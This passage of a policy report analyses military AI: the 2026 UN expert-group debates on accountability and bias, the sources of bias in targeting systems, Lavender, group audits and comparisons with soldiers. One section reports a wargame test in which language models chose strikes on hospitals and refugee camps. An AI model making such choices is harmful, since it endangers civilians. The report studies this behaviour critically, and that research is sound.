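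These provisions mostly restate existing duties. They create no new crime, do not settle the dispute over recklessness, and do not provide for compensation. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the section but added that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the later draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and in particular to keep the responsible chain of command.

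States weakened parts of the section before they adopted the report on 4 September 2026. The day before, the chair presented a revision that no longer mentioned investigation or reporting. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he wanted to keep the essence of the provision without interfering in states' internal matters. In the debate that afternoon, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate pointed out that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it did not think the sentence described an existing legal duty. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", while Panama wanted to keep "must". According to another United Nations transcript, Ukraine had argued earlier that week that the duty to have effective investigation mechanisms is already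 part of customary law. If Ukraine is right, the weaker verbs would make an existing obligation look optional.

The delegates also argued about whether a weapon's operation had to be "traceable". Israel and the United States wanted to delete the provision containing this word, and Pakistan replied that it could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without it. Britain had explained that engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs, which is different from tracing an attack to a responsible person. Investigators need both, because they might learn from a log that a drone mistook a bus for a troop carrier but would still have to find out who knew it made such mistakes.

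The group did even less about companies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises its final report for assigning no responsibility to the technology companies that build these systems, and calls for those companies to be liable. One reason for the omission is that weapons treaties usually bind states and leave each state to regulate companies through national law. The 1997 landmine treaty, for example, requires its members to punish people under their jurisdiction who make or sell the mines.

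The December draft could have worked in a similar way. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and to suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction", which might have included companies. The chair removed the first provision in September because some states objected to the treaty-like word "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. The second, as he read it out that afternoon, covered only violations relating to the use of the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye then put on record its understanding that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data. A company that carelessly trains a recogniser and sells it to an army does not use the weapon, so a state could follow the revised wording and still take no action against that company.

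## What bias means and how it enters a military agent

A carelessly trained recogniser may make mistakes about everyone equally, or mostly about the same people. Most governments that raise the subject of bias worry about the second pattern, but engineers and diplomats also use "bias" in other senses.

### Two accounts of bias

On the neutral account, bias is any systematic skew. Technical writers define it as a deviation from a standard, according to a post for the Lieber Institute, so the average height of a basketball team is biased compared with that of the general population. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a self-driving car that performs better in London because it learned from London data. Such a skew can be useful. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial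 Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank as biased towards that tank, which is what its users want.

On the value-laden account, bias is always bad, because the word covers only skews that treat some groups unfairly. Blanchard and Bruun trace the disagreement to different motives. People who use the neutral account mainly want systems to perform well, while those who use the value-laden one worry about discrimination, which researchers have documented in health care and law enforcement.

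Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states adopt a version of the value-laden account. Bias in military AI would then mean "systemically skewed performance" that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class. A one-off error would not count, because it is not systemic. The tank-hunting weapon would not count either, because its skew is justified and unrelated to social characteristics. SIPRI's 2025 report words the definition differently, describing bias as a system being "unintentionally inclined" towards or against certain people in a way that is systemic and unfair.

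### Why states disagree

In 2021 the chair of the UN expert group in Geneva proposed a paragraph saying that data sets can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias. According to a campaigner's account of the session, *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4* (Acheson, 2021), 13 states supported the paragraph and India, Russia and the United States opposed it. The opponents mainly argued that the group did not know enough about the subject. India also argued that correct programming can "remove any biases". Acheson calls the opposition denialism.

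Part of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. A government that takes it to mean any skew cannot promise to remove it, because a weapon with no skew towards military targets would be useless. The group's later drafts therefore qualified the word. The text in the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024) told states to look for "unwanted bias in data sets", and the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) told them to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias" as much as possible. The United States already used similar language in its own Directive 3000.09, which commits the Pentagon to minimising unintended bias.

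Neither adjective means "unfair". An army might want a skew that is unfair, and Acheson notes that people can program discriminatory parameters on purpose. HCSS objects instead that terms such as "bias mitigation" may not fit established standards in human rights law. Mitigating a bias only reduces it, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination could still object to whatever remained.

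### Bias and random error

Bruun and Bo, writing on an ICRC blog, imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers often use them. Suppose an army runs such a system on a town of 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the system made the same number of errors but spread them evenly among civilians.

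| Group | People | Flagged | Share flagged | Flagged if errors were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 200 | 180 | 90% | 180 |
| Migrant workers | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 38 |
| Other civilians | 8,800 | 176 | 2% | 338 |
| Total | 10,000 | 556 | | 556 |

This system classifies 9,604 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as 96 per cent accurate. Yet only 32 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. Migrant workers make up about a tenth of the town's civilians but 53 per cent of the civilians it wrongly flags.

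If the errors were spread evenly across the groups, the system would still be 96 per cent accurate, and 32 per cent of the people it flagged would still be fighters. An army that looked only at those two figures could not tell the biased system from the unbiased one. It would have to count the errors separately for each group, in a sample large enough to rule out chance.

Removing the bias would not make this a good system. If it flagged only 2 per cent of migrant workers, it would wrongly flag 196 civilians instead of 376, but those civilians would still outnumber the 180 fighters because the base rate of fighters is low.

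Statisticians use "bias" in a narrower sense. *The issue of bias* (Colijn and Podar, 2024) defines it as any flaw that makes a statistical estimate differ from the true value. Taken literally, this includes random error, but statisticians usually mean an error that remains after averaging many estimates. For example, software that counts the people in buildings is statistically biased if it reports ten too few every time, but only inaccurate if it reports ten too many in one building and ten too few in the next. If the ten people it leaves out are always in wheelchairs, it is also biased in the sense of being unfair.

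Automation bias is a tendency of a system's users, so the UN drafts list it separately. It can make the system's own bias more harmful, because users who trust the output are less likely to notice it. Colijn and Podar objected that the 2024 draft covered only automation bias and bias in data sets, although bias can enter a system in other ways.

### Bias from society

SIPRI groups these ways into three sources: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use.

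Bias from society can enter even through accurate records. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, including 100 fighters. The army has watched the northern district closely and correctly identified 40 fighters there, but only 10 in the southern one. A system trained on these records will treat northerners as four times as likely to be fighters, although the true rates are equal. Blanchard and Bruun describe the same effect in records of terrorist cells from places that security forces have watched more than others.

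Deleting the district from the records may not solve the problem, because the software can infer where someone lives from other data, such as their dialect or the mast their phone connects to.

Society also influences which examples are available. SIPRI warns that, because of skewed media reports, the internet may contain more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, so a system trained on them may be more likely to mark black people as threats. In Blanchard and Bruun's example, engineers use Western churches as the model for protected civilian buildings, and the system might then fail to recognise places of worship outside the West.

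### Bias from development

Engineers decide how to label the data, which features to use and how to measure success. They also choose proxies, measurable stand-ins for things the system cannot measure directly.

At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, experts discussed a hypothetical loitering munition that attacks people but holds its fire if it detects arms raised above the head, a proxy for surrender. Several participants objected that people in different cultures surrender in different ways. Someone with a broken arm might also be unable to make the gesture. Surrender is rare, so the training data may contain few examples of it, and even fewer of the less common gestures.

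An overall success score can hide this fault. If 5 surrenders in 100 take a form the engineers did not consider, a munition that ignores all five can still score 95 per cent. Engineers who judge it by that score have little reason to look for the cause of the five failures.

### Bias from use

A system can also become biased after it enters service. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities in a population may rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. Software trained on pre-war data would then work worst for this growing group.

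This is a form of distribution shift, but a shift produces bias only if it makes the system treat some group unjustifiably worse. The recogniser described earlier, which took covered trucks for military ones, became biased against farmers at harvest time. A drone trained to find propane tanks, as the one in Zaporizhzhia reportedly was, could become biased in a similar way. If an army sent it over villages where households keep such tanks in their yards, it would endanger those households more than families in flats with mains gas.

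*Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) describes how a biased system can also create evidence that seems to prove it right. In the example of the two districts, the army might follow the system's advice and send four patrols north for every one it sends south. If each patrol is equally likely to find a fighter, the army will again find four times as many in the north. Engineers who add these results to the training data will see no sign of a mistake.

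### Labels without ground truth

It is much harder to check whether a photograph shows a combatant than whether it shows a fuel tank, which someone can go and inspect. In a war between states, uniforms usually identify combatants. In a war against an armed group, as SIPRI explains, people become lawful targets mainly through what they do, such as taking a direct part in the fighting. A picture or a phone record seldom proves that, and a person's status can change from one week to the next. Often there is no ground truth, meaning no independent record of the right answer, so the label is only somebody's judgment, perhaps an analyst's opinion or an inference from the fact that the army once attacked the person.

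Training fits a system to its labels, whether or not they are right. Suppose analysts label 1,000 people as fighters, but 200 of them are civilians. A system that reproduces every label will get a perfect score if testers check it against the same analysts' labels, even though a fifth of the people it marks as fighters are civilians.

If analysts keep making the same labelling mistake, the system learns it as a rule. Random mistakes do less damage because they tend to cancel out in a large data set. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of people digging beside a road at night. An army might treat this as a sign that they are planting bombs, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. The article also refers to reports that regularly changing phone numbers could be one of the signs used to classify someone in Gaza as a combatant. Civilians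 there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or their service in the fighting.

The main weakness in India's argument is the lack of ground truth, since programmers can correct a bias only if they know the right answers. Just Security takes almost the opposite view, that every computer system is biased against something or someone in certain contexts. That is plausible on the neutral account of bias, but a skewed system need not be unfair to anyone. A gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea may recognise one type of missile better than another without putting any group of civilians at a disadvantage.

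### Military-age men

One common assumption is that men of fighting age in a certain place are fighters. This assumption is older than military AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite studies of it by Sarah Shoker and Kevin Jon Heller. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the US government counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2016 the government denied treating all military-age men near a target as combatants.

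Suppose an army did count the dead in this way and trained a system on its records. The records would label every man of fighting age killed in a strike a "fighter", and the people labelled "civilian" would all be women, children and old men. Sex and age would predict the label almost perfectly. Carrying a weapon would be a weaker predictor, because many of the men would have been unarmed. The system would therefore learn to classify men of fighting age as fighters. If the engineers removed sex and age from the data, it could still use height, gait and clothing as proxies.

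Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI both replicates and amplifies human bias. Amplification can happen when a system turns a tendency in its data into a rule. For example, if 60 per cent of the young men in the records are labelled "fighter", a system that has no other evidence and always picks the more likely label will label every young man a fighter.

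The final human check may rely on the same assumption. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military said that analysts had to examine targets independently, and Kahn and colleagues doubt that operators had only seconds to decide. If the report is accurate, the check could reveal that a fighter's phone had passed to a woman, but not that the system had mistaken a civilian man for a fighter.

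### Two pathways to harm

According to SIPRI, bias can harm civilians by causing a system to mistake them for threats or fail to detect them.

The system in the prepaid-phone example mistakes civilian migrant workers for threats. A system that has learned that groups of armed young men are enemy units can make the same mistake about men who carry rifles to hunt or fire them into the air at a celebration. A system might also interpret a deaf person's failure to respond as hostile. Software that looks for temporary command posts might mistake a building for one because people gather there to pray.

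The other pathway mainly concerns software that estimates how many civilians are near a target. If its training data contained no people in wheelchairs, it may not detect them. It may also use phone activity as a proxy for the presence of civilians. Suppose 60 people live in a block of flats and 20 of them, mostly old or poor, have no phone. The software would report 40 residents. A commander who would have called off the attack at an estimate of 60 might then go ahead, which would endanger all the residents, including the 40 the software counted.

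A characteristic that protects people in one system can endanger them in another. An old man with no phone will never appear on a list of suspicious phone users, but an estimate of how many people are present will miss him if it is based on phone activity. Testers therefore cannot conclude that a targeting process is fair to him just because it seldom marks people like him as threats.

### Accurate on average

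It is harder to say whether a profile is biased if it uses age or sex and is usually right. Suppose that, after a rocket launch, a drone films 200 people in a compound. Of the 100 men of military age, 80 are fighters. The other 100 people are women, children and old men, and 4 of them are fighters. The army's profile marks every man of military age as a fighter. Of the people it marks, 80 per cent are fighters, and it classifies 176 of the 200 people correctly. But it marks all 20 civilian men of military age and none of the other 96 civilians.

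Whether this profile is biased depends on the definition. If it gives each marked man an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter, it has no statistical bias, because 80 per cent of the marked men are fighters. On the neutral account, it is biased towards men, just as the tank-hunting weapon is biased towards tanks. On Blanchard and Bruun's definition, it is biased only if the difference in treatment is unjustifiable.

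SIPRI's later definition covers only unintentional bias. It could apply if the software had learned the profile from old records, but not if an officer had deliberately written it, even though the 20 civilian men would be in the same danger. The UN draft's phrase "unintended bias" also excludes deliberate bias. Bruun and Bo avoid this problem by saying that bias is "often" unintentional, which allows for cases where it is deliberate.

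SIPRI offers a test, based on human rights law, for whether a distinction like the profile's is justifiable or arbitrary. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule behind the test applies to targeting. A distinction is arbitrary if it treats people unfavourably, treats others in a relevantly similar situation better, is based on an identifiable characteristic such as age or gender, and has no objective and reasonable justification. The profile's treatment of a civilian man in the compound easily meets the first three conditions, because it marks him for attack based on his age and sex but does not mark the civilian woman beside him, so only the justification is in dispute.

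Defenders of the profile can point out that a man of military age in this compound is 20 times as likely to be a fighter as anyone else there. Some of the experts SIPRI cites believe the law gives armies broad discretion over their target profiles. Ignoring age and sex could also do more harm, for example if the army treated everyone in the compound as a fighter, endangering all 116 civilians.

Other experts reply that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person's status. The 80 per cent figure describes the men as a group and does not show what any one of them has done. It also applies only to this compound, and in a nearby market the same profile might misidentify nearly everyone who fits it.

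The strongest objection is that better evidence may be available. Suppose that after another ten minutes the drone has filmed 70 people handling rockets or other weapons, and 68 of them are fighters. A profile based on what people do would find 12 fewer fighters than the original one, but it would wrongly mark 2 civilians instead of 20. The army would then have no good reason to attack the remaining men just for their age and sex. If the army could not wait the ten minutes, it might still be able to attack the launcher and count the people around it as possible civilians when weighing the expected harm.

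Age and sex can therefore be a reason to look more closely at someone, but they are not enough to justify an attack. Looking more closely can also reinforce bias, because an army that mostly watches men will mostly find male fighters, and its engineers may use those records to train the next system.

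## How large the biases are and what can be done about them

Armies publish very little about how often their systems make mistakes about different groups of people. Most of the available figures therefore come from civilian systems that do similar work, such as software that helps cars avoid pedestrians.

### Tests of civilian systems

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. The researchers added 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone to the images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

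The evidence on skin tone is weaker. A 2023 preprint of the same study reported a gap of about 7.5 points between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, but the abstract of the published version no longer mentions it. In 2019, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found a gap of about five points with other detectors.

A gap like the one for children would matter to an army that uses such software to estimate who is near a target. Suppose 60 adults and 40 children are sheltering in a school, and the software misses 20 per cent of the adults and 40 per cent of the children. It would report 48 adults and 24 children, leaving the commander unaware of 28 people, 16 of them children.

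These figures show that gaps occur, but not how large they would be in a weapon. A car's camera points along the street, while a drone's camera points down and is often thermal, registering heat instead of colour. With a thermal camera, skin tone might affect detection much less, but children could still be harder to detect because they are smaller than adults.

Error rates for people with disabilities are harder to find. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian expert on inclusive design, has described a test of experimental driving software. She showed it a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and the software chose to drive into the friend. The developers then trained it on more images of wheelchair users, and it made the same choice with greater confidence. Treviranus presumed it had learned that wheelchairs usually go the other way.

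The largest tests of bias have been on face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. The rate at which an algorithm mistook one person for another often differed 10- to 100-fold between demographic groups. In one set of good-quality photographs, this error rate was highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. These results are relevant to military practice, since a post for the Lieber Institute describes a facial recognition programme that Israel reportedly runs at checkpoints in Gaza.

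### Regional bias in language models

A language model could endanger some populations more than others by recommending harsher attacks in some parts of the world. Drinkall tested for this by setting the same air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Six unnamed nations, all controlled by the same model, could each take three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran ten crises per region with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

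Gemini struck at least one civilian target in about a sixth of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in two-thirds. The region made no statistically significant difference to these strikes, but it did affect strikes on dual-use targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini struck dual-use targets 82 per cent more often in the Middle East and 56 per cent more often in Eastern Europe, and Llama struck them 48 per cent more often in Eastern Europe.

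These differences may not be unfair. Railway stations and bridges usually matter less in a conflict at sea, and the models' choices may reflect that. But ten crises per region are too few to rule out a sizeable regional difference in strikes on civilians. The nations were also anonymous, so the test could not reveal a bias against a particular people. Drinkall suggests repeating it with named states. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made all the models more aggressive.

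The choice of model mattered more than the region. An army that tested only for regional bias could approve Llama, even though Llama struck civilian targets far more often than Gemini did.

### Lavender

The most detailed public allegations about bias in a system used in war concern Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their patterns of communication, and looked for the same ones in other people. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

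The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of these marks by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers act on the marks without examining the intelligence behind them.

The remaining 10 per cent is the share of marks that were wrong, not the false positive rate. If it applied to all 37,000 marks, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The sample leaves some uncertainty. For example, if the staff checked 300 marks and found 30 mistakes, the true share could plausibly lie between 7 and 14 per cent, which would mean that between about 2,600 and 5,200 people were wrongly marked.

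The moving threshold is a bigger problem. One officer said the army lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets. Suppose the system marks 10,000 people at a high threshold, 10 per cent of them wrongly. Lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people with lower scores, 40 per cent of them wrongly marked. The system has then wrongly marked 3,000 of 15,000 people, or 20 per cent, and a sample taken at the high threshold would not reveal the increase.

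It is also unclear what counted as a correct mark. The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of affiliation, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct mark, and the true share of civilians would be higher than 10 per cent.

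The officers also described mistakes about police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. These errors are systematic because they fall on people with innocent links to Hamas members or to the government. But the published figures do not break the errors down by group, so nobody outside the army can tell how large the disparity was.

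Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", which could help to explain these errors. Engineers label some people as known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the program looks for unlabelled people who resemble the militants. Because the engineers don't label any confirmed civilians, the program has little information for distinguishing a fighter from a clerk who phones the same people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, adds that there is no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it.

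The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. In a reply to *The Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must verify every target independently.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Human Rights Watch, he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. +972 Magazine quotes him as saying that the unit ranked the results and set the threshold, but that people made the final decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that Israel had a scoring tool of this kind, but the 10 per cent figure and the hasty checks are based on accounts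 from anonymous officers. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tool.

Acheson sees the reported check that a target was male as categorising all men as militants. The officers described a narrower rule, under which a man also needed a high score. They said the army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

### Civilians whose phones are off

Human Rights Watch also examined an Israeli tool that could cause the opposite error, missing civilians who are present. The tool used phone locations to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza and showed the results on a map of 620 blocks, each coloured by how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that the tool helped them decide what the army could do in each place and which weapons to use.

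Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for some 2.3 million people. Israel then cut the power lines and blocked fuel, which left many people unable to charge their phones. On a population map based on phone activity, a family with a dead battery may look the same as a family that has left. The error would be largest where people had the least access to electricity.

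In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what seemed to be related data in the source code of an Israeli military website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the figures, but using them without adjustment would have left out a decade of population growth.

### Better data

To reduce errors of both kinds, SIPRI recommends training systems on data from the place where the army will use them, and making sure the data covers local minorities, family structures and dialects. The NIST tests offer some support for this. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, perhaps because their developers had trained them on more of those faces. But Treviranus's example shows that more data about a group may not help its less typical members.

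SIPRI warns that collecting local data may also require more surveillance of local people and intrude on their privacy. Lavender is an extreme case, since it reportedly drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's residents. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel's collection of such data appears to violate the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The reported mistakes happened despite all that surveillance. Probably few systems have had data on so much of the population they were used on, but having data about everyone does not correct the error of labelling civil defence workers as militants.

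The case for collecting better data is strongest for software that only has to detect people. Engineers can film volunteers in wheelchairs, or children at play with their parents' consent, without spying on anyone. Software that has to decide who is a fighter needs records of what people do and whom they know. Collecting those records invades privacy much more, and the labels are much less certain.

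Developers may also not know where an army will use their product. SIPRI points out that many military systems build on general-purpose models that private companies have already trained. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but companies often keep this data secret.

### Audits by group

An audit by group counts a system's errors separately for each group. SIPRI suggests making this part of the legal review of new weapons.

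Audits of this kind have worked for civilian products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), which Acheson cites, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji later repeated the test, all three companies' programs had improved, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent. Public pressure probably helped, and an army that keeps its audits secret would not face it.

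Auditors also need a lot of data. Suppose a system wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians in one group and 4 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, auditors need about 1,140 civilians from each group. Dividing people by five age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups gives 40 combinations, so auditors would need about 45,000 confirmed civilians to cover them all.

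### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Auditors also have to decide which measure should be equal across groups. One option is equal error rates, where the system catches the same share of fighters in every group and wrongly flags the same share of civilians. Another is equal reliability, where a flagged person is as likely to be a fighter in one group as in another. When the proportion of fighters differs between groups, a system that makes mistakes generally cannot meet both standards.

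Suppose a system flags 80 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians in two districts of 1,000 people each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 200 | 40 |
| Fighters flagged | 160 | 32 |
| Civilians flagged | 40 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 40% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is half as likely to be correct in District B. For 80 per cent of the flags there to be correct while the system still catches 32 fighters, it could flag only 8 of the 960 civilians, or 0.8 per cent. A civilian in District A would then be six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in District B.

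The reason is a short formula. Let *p* be the base rate of fighters, *t* the share of fighters flagged and *f* the false positive rate. The odds that a flag is right are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

In District A this gives 0.25 × 16, or 4 to 1. In District B it gives about 0.042 × 16, or 2 to 3. If *t* and *f* are the same in both districts, the odds are equal only if *p* is also equal. The exceptions are a system that never flags a civilian and one that never flags a fighter.

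The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. The company behind it replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

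An army can avoid the conflict by setting minimum standards instead of requiring equality. It could demand, for example, that at least 95 per cent of flags be right in every group and that the false positive rate not exceed 0.1 per cent in any. Results could still differ between groups. Minimum standards also remove the incentive to achieve equality by treating the better-off group worse. The system in the example would fail in both districts, and the army should not use its flags as grounds for an attack in either.

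### Limits on targets

Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. This would rule out attacks on people and on objects that are military only because of their use, such as a house that serves as a command post. A weapon that targets only tanks does not have to interpret gestures, clothing or gatherings, so cultural bias has much less influence on what it attacks. Unlike better data and audits, this limit also protects groups that nobody thought to include.

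The limit on targets is not enough without the limit on places, because a weapon that attacks only tanks may still fail to detect a wheelchair user beside one. Together, the limits would also bar autonomous weapons from attacking some lawful targets, including enemy soldiers in the open.

Stop Killer Robots argues that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and gives this as a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not cover Lavender as the officers describe it, because people approved the attacks.

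For decision-support systems, SIPRI recommends checking each output against other sources, but leaves open whether busy users can also look for bias. Judging by the reported numbers, the army could probably have checked more thoroughly. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 marks takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in less than three weeks.

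### Adverse distinction and precautions

No rule of IHL mentions bias in software. The closest rule is the ban on adverse distinction, which forbids treating people worse because of their race, religion, sex or similar characteristics. It clearly protects people in a party's power, such as prisoners of war. According to SIPRI, it also covers indirect discrimination, such as when a camp serves every prisoner the same meal and some cannot eat it for religious reasons.

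It is unclear whether the ban also applies to targeting. Some states and experts have said it does, but most states have not addressed the question. If it does apply, an army might violate it by using software that consistently overlooks a minority when counting civilians.

Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may be a legal duty even if the ban does not apply, because of the duty to take precautions. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

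1. The duty protects the whole civilian population, which includes people of every age, sex, ethnicity and disability.
2. If an army could reasonably have foreseen that its software would misidentify or overlook some of them, and could feasibly have reduced the danger, it had to do so.
3. An army that negligently fails to do this may breach its duty even if it intended no harm.

SIPRI adds that the duty arguably begins when developers choose the training data. This is the most disputable part of the argument, because the treaty rule on verifying targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and engineers usually do neither. Even if the duty does not begin that early, the argument still covers a commander who has seen an audit and ignores it.

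An army could satisfy the duty of precautions by reducing everyone's risk as far as feasible, even if one group remained in more danger than another. The ban on adverse distinction would also require an objective and reasonable justification for the remaining difference.

### Bias in the 2026 draft

The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group in Geneva, the CCW GGE on LAWS, covered unintended bias and automation bias. By September 2026 these provisions had become paragraphs 41 and 42 of the draft report, and the debate was mainly about how strong they should be.

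Two days before the group adopted its report, Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, it argued that mitigating bias is one of the precautions the law already requires, and that precautions are "a duty, not an option". Peru, supported by Panama, wanted to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible", which is closer to the wording of the existing rule on precautions. Mozambique supported keeping both paragraphs and mentioned bias in AI models as well as in data. Spain accepted the chair's wording, including the verbs.

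No state that spoke in that session objected to having provisions on bias, though Ukraine referred to proposals to move them into other paragraphs. India, Russia and the United States, which had opposed a paragraph on bias in 2021, did not speak during the session.

The adopted report leaves open whether any future instrument will be binding, so the word "must" would not by itself have created a legal duty. But if Ukraine is right about precautions, states already have such a duty.

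## The comparison with human soldiers

Soldiers also act unpredictably, act on prejudice and often go unpunished. If they are worse than machines in these respects, keeping machines out of war because of the three challenges could lead to more civilian deaths. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) accuses critics of comparing these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and is immune to fear and anger.

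*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) gives an example of what real soldiers do. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of women and girls cutting grass in an area where Americans had been attacked before. The women and girls had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers mistook them for men and their sickles for guns, and killed one and injured four. The youngest victim was six years old.

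Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of situation only if it proves that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard sooner in the air and at sea than in street fighting, where they may never meet it. He also asks what the moral argument against the machines is if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers.

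### Arkin's case for machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gave six reasons to expect that machines could eventually respect the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clear, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It feels no anger, and it can carry better sensors than human eyes. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes, which Arkin thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* crew's decision to shoot down an airliner. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report any crimes they commit.

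His evidence on soldiers comes mainly from an anonymous survey of 1,320 US soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
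| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

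Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on a political science blog, emphasises that about 90 per cent of respondents reported no mistreatment, in a war where insurgents hid among civilians. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops who had thoughts of mistreating people did not act on them. This is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who admitted mistreating someone. Most of the survey's questions were about attitudes, and the one about conduct covered kicks and broken property, not unlawful killing. The survey therefore does not show how often soldiers attack the wrong people, and it does not compare them with machines.

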